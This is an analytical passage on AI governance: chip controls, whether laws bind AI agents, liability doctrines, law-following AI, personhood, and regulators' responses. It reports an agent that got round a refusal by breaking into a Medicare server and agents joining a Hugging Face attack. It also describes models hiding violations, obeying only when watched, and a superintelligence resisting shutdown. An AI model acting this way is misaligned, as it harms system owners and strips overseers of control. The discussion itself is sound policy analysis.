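Restricting chips is the most promising first step. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips. If a few governments restricted these firms, nobody could quickly replace them. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, although VOA notes that it has licensed sales of some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. So far it has aimed to stay ahead, but a treaty could use the same controls to limit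 everyone.

Restricting sales would not affect the chips that companies already own. Those chips need electricity, and large-scale use is hard to conceal. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as about 800,000 American homes and gives off nearly all of that energy as heat. A government could order the grid operator to disconnect it. Some companies generate their own power with gas turbines, but the government could cut their fuel supply. If a government wanted to stop training but let hospitals and banks keep using existing models, it would have to send inspectors instead. Cutting the power would stop both, because they run on the same chips.

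Small projects are much easier to hide. A thousand chips that use 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, need about as much electricity as 1,200 homes and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. They are too few to train a leading model today, but better software keeps reducing the number of chips a given model requires. If software efficiency continued to double every four and a half months, a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 400 in three years. A ban would slow this trend, because researchers need many chips for their experiments, but it probably wouldn't end it. The authorities would have to keep lowering the permitted number of chips or restrict research into more efficient software. Restricting that research would be close to the limit on knowledge that Joy proposed.

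## Whether human rules apply to AI

A treaty on chips or a compulsory wait between training runs would bind governments and companies. Whether any rule binds an AI system itself is a separate question, and people who call AI "beyond human rules" may mean three different things. The first is that no rule covers it, just as no treaty in 1957 settled whether Sputnik could fly over other countries. The second is that it can't follow rules, just as a newborn baby can't. The third is that nobody can enforce the rules against it, as with an anonymous swindler in a country that never extradites anyone. A legislature can fill a gap in the law, but a new law doesn't solve the other two problems.

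The laws of physics bind every AI, but they differ from human laws because nothing can break them. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's law of gravity, physicists eventually replaced the law, whereas a speed limit is still valid when a driver exceeds it.

### Why a storm cannot break a rule

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent was refused some of the information it requested, and then got round the restriction. It had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from Australia's national health statistics agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics website run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands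 on the server through a public page, without a password. It read program files and settings, and saved a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

The comparison with nature fails mainly because a system that responds to instructions can obey or break a human rule, while a storm can do neither. The agent could have stopped when the website refused it, as a few of the agents at Hugging Face did when other agents urged them to join the attack.

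A practical way to test whether rules apply to AI is to change a rule and see whether the AI's behaviour changes. Rewording an order has no effect on a storm, but OpenAI's models could become far less likely to attack computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Someone who agrees with Searle will object that a program can't really obey a prohibition because it doesn't understand it, but the test doesn't depend on settling that dispute.

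Current AI systems also break rules too often for anyone to rely on them to comply. Suppose an agent obeys a prohibition in 999 of every 1,000 tasks where breaking it would help. A person with that record would seem honest, but a company that runs a million such tasks would have about 1,000 violations.

### Managing and blaming

The philosopher P. F. Strawson described two ways of responding to harm in his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. If a man treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent him only if he acted out of contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are responses to the attitude people show towards us through their conduct. Strawson contrasted them with an "objective" attitude, in which we see somebody as a problem to manage, treat or train. We take this attitude, for example, towards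 very young children and people whose illness prevents them from taking part in ordinary relationships.

People mostly manage AI, which is all they can do with a storm. OpenAI quarantined the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and changed how it trains later models, and people blamed the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that when an Australian parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in October about the Medicare breach, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said, "I want to begin with an apology." Asking the AI agent for an apology would have been pointless. A model's weights don't change while it runs, so a reproach can affect it only while the text remains in its input, whereas a person who accepts blame may behave differently for years.

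The ability to follow rules is therefore not enough for responsibility. A four-year-old can break a rule on purpose, but people hold the parents responsible for the damage. Current AI is similar. People can give it instructions, which they can't do with a storm, but they have little reason to blame it when it ignores them. That might change if an AI remembered what it had done, showed lasting concern for the people it had harmed, and changed its conduct because it accepted a criticism. Philosophers who think no program can care about anything would consider even this behavior only a good imitation of concern.

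Treating an AI as either a culprit or a force of nature distracts people from asking what the developer did. Critics such as Khlaaf have made this objection to talk of rogue AI.

### Acts of God

In English law, nobody is liable for harm caused by an act of God, which is a natural event, with no human part in it, that no reasonable care could have foreseen or prevented. In 1876 the Court of Appeal considered the case of a landowner whose ornamental lakes burst in an exceptional storm and swept away four bridges. A jury had found that she was not careless, and she didn't have to pay.

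Courts have also rejected this excuse from people who interfered with nature. The Scottish town of Greenock altered the course of a stream to make a paddling pool. After extraordinary rain, the stream overflowed and damaged the property of two railway companies. In 1917 the House of Lords held the town liable because the old channel would have carried the water away safely.

*Force majeure* is a related idea from French law that now appears in many commercial contracts. It is broader than an act of God, since it can include wars and strikes. Typically, the party must have been unable to control the event, foresee it, or avoid its effects through reasonable measures.

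An AI agent can't be an act of God, because people built it and set it running. OpenAI would also have trouble meeting the tests for force majeure in the Medicare case, because its own agent ran without the safeguards that the company puts on its public models. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), one expert thought the company could easily have prevented the breach.

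OpenAI's best argument is that it couldn't have foreseen the breach. Nobody outside the AI companies had heard of such a breach in June, and Kwon spoke of the "novelty of this situation". But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. In a British case of 1963, workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have expected burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could claim damages because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child. Likewise, OpenAI didn't need to foresee an attack on Medicare, only that an agent with internet access and some hacking skill might break into something.

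Saying that its models are unpredictable doesn't help a developer either. A company that knows it can't predict what its agents will do also knows that they may cause harm it hasn't thought of. Under English law, the keeper of a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if he took every care, because everybody knows that tigers are dangerous.

The victim of an AI agent might have a better claim to force majeure than the agent's developer. If another company's agent shut down a hospital supplier's computers, and the supplier had taken reasonable precautions, the supplier's contracts might excuse late deliveries.

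However, a developer might test an agent thoroughly, use every known safeguard and still cause a kind of harm that nobody had imagined. A negligence claim would probably fail because the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would bear the loss. Lawmakers could prevent this by making developers pay regardless of fault, as many countries do with the operators of nuclear power stations. The argument for such a rule is that the developer profits from the risk and can insure against it. But the rule can't make anyone guard against an unimagined danger, and it might discourage useful products. Developers also can't claim that a kind of harm was unimaginable once it is publicly known. Since the disclosures of July 2026, no AI company can say this about a break-in by its agents.

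### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Liability rules apply to developers, usually after the harm has occurred. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose also designing AI agents to follow the law. They define AI agents as systems that can do computer tasks as competently as human experts, and warn that such systems will be increasingly able to do things that would be crimes if a person did them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an analysis of the proposal, explains that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people the agents work for.

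The proposal draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, such as employees and brokers. That law developed on the assumption that a human agent has an independent duty to obey the law. If a manager orders an accountant to falsify the books, the accountant may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An AI agent designed only to be loyal would have neither reason to refuse, so a dishonest manager could have the books falsified without a willing accomplice.

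AI agents that follow illegal orders are most dangerous in government. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before giving agents government power, officials should verify that they will obey the law even when instructed to break it. A ruler who wants to imprison opponents illegally needs police officers, clerks and guards, and some of them may refuse. Replacing them with AI agents that follow every order would remove that obstacle.

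Law has some advantages over ethics as a standard for machines. Legislatures publish it, courts settle disputes about it, and people who disagree about morality can still agree that burglary is illegal. But an agent that obeyed every law in a dictatorship would report dissidents, and one that works in several countries may face conflicting laws. Requiring agents to obey only the laws against serious crimes would avoid many of these problems, but not all.

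Human laws may also fit AI agents badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but could do damage at the speed and scale of AI. One patient who provisionally books three appointments at a clinic is a minor nuisance. If 100,000 agents did the same for their users, they would hold 300,000 appointments without breaking any law. The paper's own example is financial markets, where many sophisticated agents could learn to evade the rules against manipulation. Many offences also depend on intent. A false statement is normally fraud only if the speaker knew it was false or didn't care, and courts have no settled way to decide what an AI knew.

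The most serious difficulty is technical, because developers would have to instil respect for the law with much the same training methods that failed to keep OpenAI's agents within their tasks. An agent might also obey the law only when it expected someone to be watching. Vinge's objection that competition will favour machines without built-in rules also applies to law-following, unless governments require every developer to build it in.

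*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that working machines are "embodiments of law". This is true of a railway signal, which cannot choose to ignore the rule it applies, but much less true of an agent that can read a rule, write down what it forbids and then break it. The paper considers it naive to assume that the legal order will simply adapt to superintelligence. It also recalls an earlier prediction, since proved wrong, that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

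### Whether an AI should be a legal person

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies are legal persons although nobody thinks they are conscious, so an AI wouldn't have to be conscious to become one. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea, and the Commission didn't take it up. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

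Supporters argue that personhood would give victims someone to sue when they can't show which human was at fault. If an AI could own money and make enforceable contracts, it would also have something to lose, and so a reason to keep its bargains. This is close to Hanson's hope that people and machines could settle their conflicts through law.

Critics of legal personhood for AI answer that companies would use it to avoid liability. Suppose that an AI with €1 million of its own causes €50 million of damage. If the AI alone is liable, the victims recover 2% of their losses. They could recover the rest if the developer remained liable too, but then personhood would add very little. An AI that could own property could also buy computing power, which would make it harder to control.

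It is also unclear what would count as one person. A court might count the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were in contact before the Hugging Face attack as 1,200 persons, or as one person for each model they ran on. If it ordered the deletion of one agent, identical copies could keep running. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid much of this problem by proposing that AI agents have legal duties without the full rights of a person.

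### Enforcing a rule against an agent

Fines deter people because they want to keep their money, and prison deters them because their years are limited. An AI agent normally has no money of its own, and a program paused for ten years can resume exactly where it stopped. People can still switch the AI off, which protects the public as locking up a burglar does. They can also retrain the model to make the forbidden behaviour less likely, but training penalises only the violations people detect. If undetected violations earn rewards, the model may learn to hide them.

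The usual solution is to enforce the rule against people. In 1990 an American court convicted Robert Morris for releasing his computer worm and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. He hadn't intended the damage, but an appeal court held that this was no defence because he had intended the worm to enter computers without permission.

The Medicare breach is harder to prosecute because the offence of unauthorised access requires intent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant the agent to enter the server. A lawyer told Information Age that such offences fit the agent itself poorly because it isn't a legal person.

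### Australia after the Medicare breach

OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of earlier runs. It told the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address the public uses to report security flaws. Nobody there noticed the message until the next afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

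At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon accepted that OpenAI should have told the agency much sooner, and agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. OpenAI's agents had obtained data from at least five Australian government websites, some of it not public, and the company had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching old records for more. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that reporting such breaches was voluntary, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and said they would welcome a law that required it.

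In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review. The planned law, which he expects to introduce in 2027, would require companies to report breaches and would create a regulator able to impose large penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review made 18 recommendations and that the government is considering an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI. Liability would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable steps, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in. Britain has used the same approach to corporate bribery since 2011.

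OpenAI has not been charged with a crime so far. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. The breach exposed a gap in the rules, but a parliament can fix it by changing what a company has to report and when it is guilty of a crime.

### American and European investigations

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who avoids "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and concludes that companies should be liable. He thinks nobody would ask what to do about a tool that did what someone told it to do. That doesn't quite fit the recent incidents,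 in which nobody told the agents to break into anything. But his conclusion doesn't depend on it, since people would blame a manufacturer even more readily if its chainsaw started by itself.

In October the FTC ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC did not say whether it had found any violation when it confirmed the inquiry. The day before the order, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. These actions rely on existing general laws, so American companies are subject to rules even though Congress has passed no broad AI law.

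Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that provide them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. If it put the chance of that fine at one in ten, the expected cost would be €60 million, and it might still break the rules if doing so saved it more than that.

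Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents. Some say it applies only to models already on the market, and the models in these incidents were still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. That rule alone would apply only after containment had failed, but the Act also requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

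Both companies answered the Commission's questions by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has not fined either company.

### What could put an AI beyond the rules

Some rules already cover AI, although Australia found gaps in them. AI can follow rules, but not reliably enough for anyone to depend on it. People can enforce the rules only partly. They can shut down an agent and penalise the company that runs it, but fining or jailing the agent itself would be useless. Enforcement is weakest when there is no such company, for example when an unknown person runs an open-weight model on rented computers in another country.

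A superintelligence would probably understand human law better than any judge, so if it broke the law, it would not be because it was unable to follow it. New kinds of action might fall outside existing laws, but legislators could respond as long as somebody could apply the new laws. Human rules could, however, become unenforceable. All present enforcement depends on people being able to switch the system off or penalise someone else who can. If a superintelligence could prevent anyone from switching it off, its developer might still owe damages, but a court order to the developer would not stop the system. Rules for developers would have to work before that point, while developers could still obey them.
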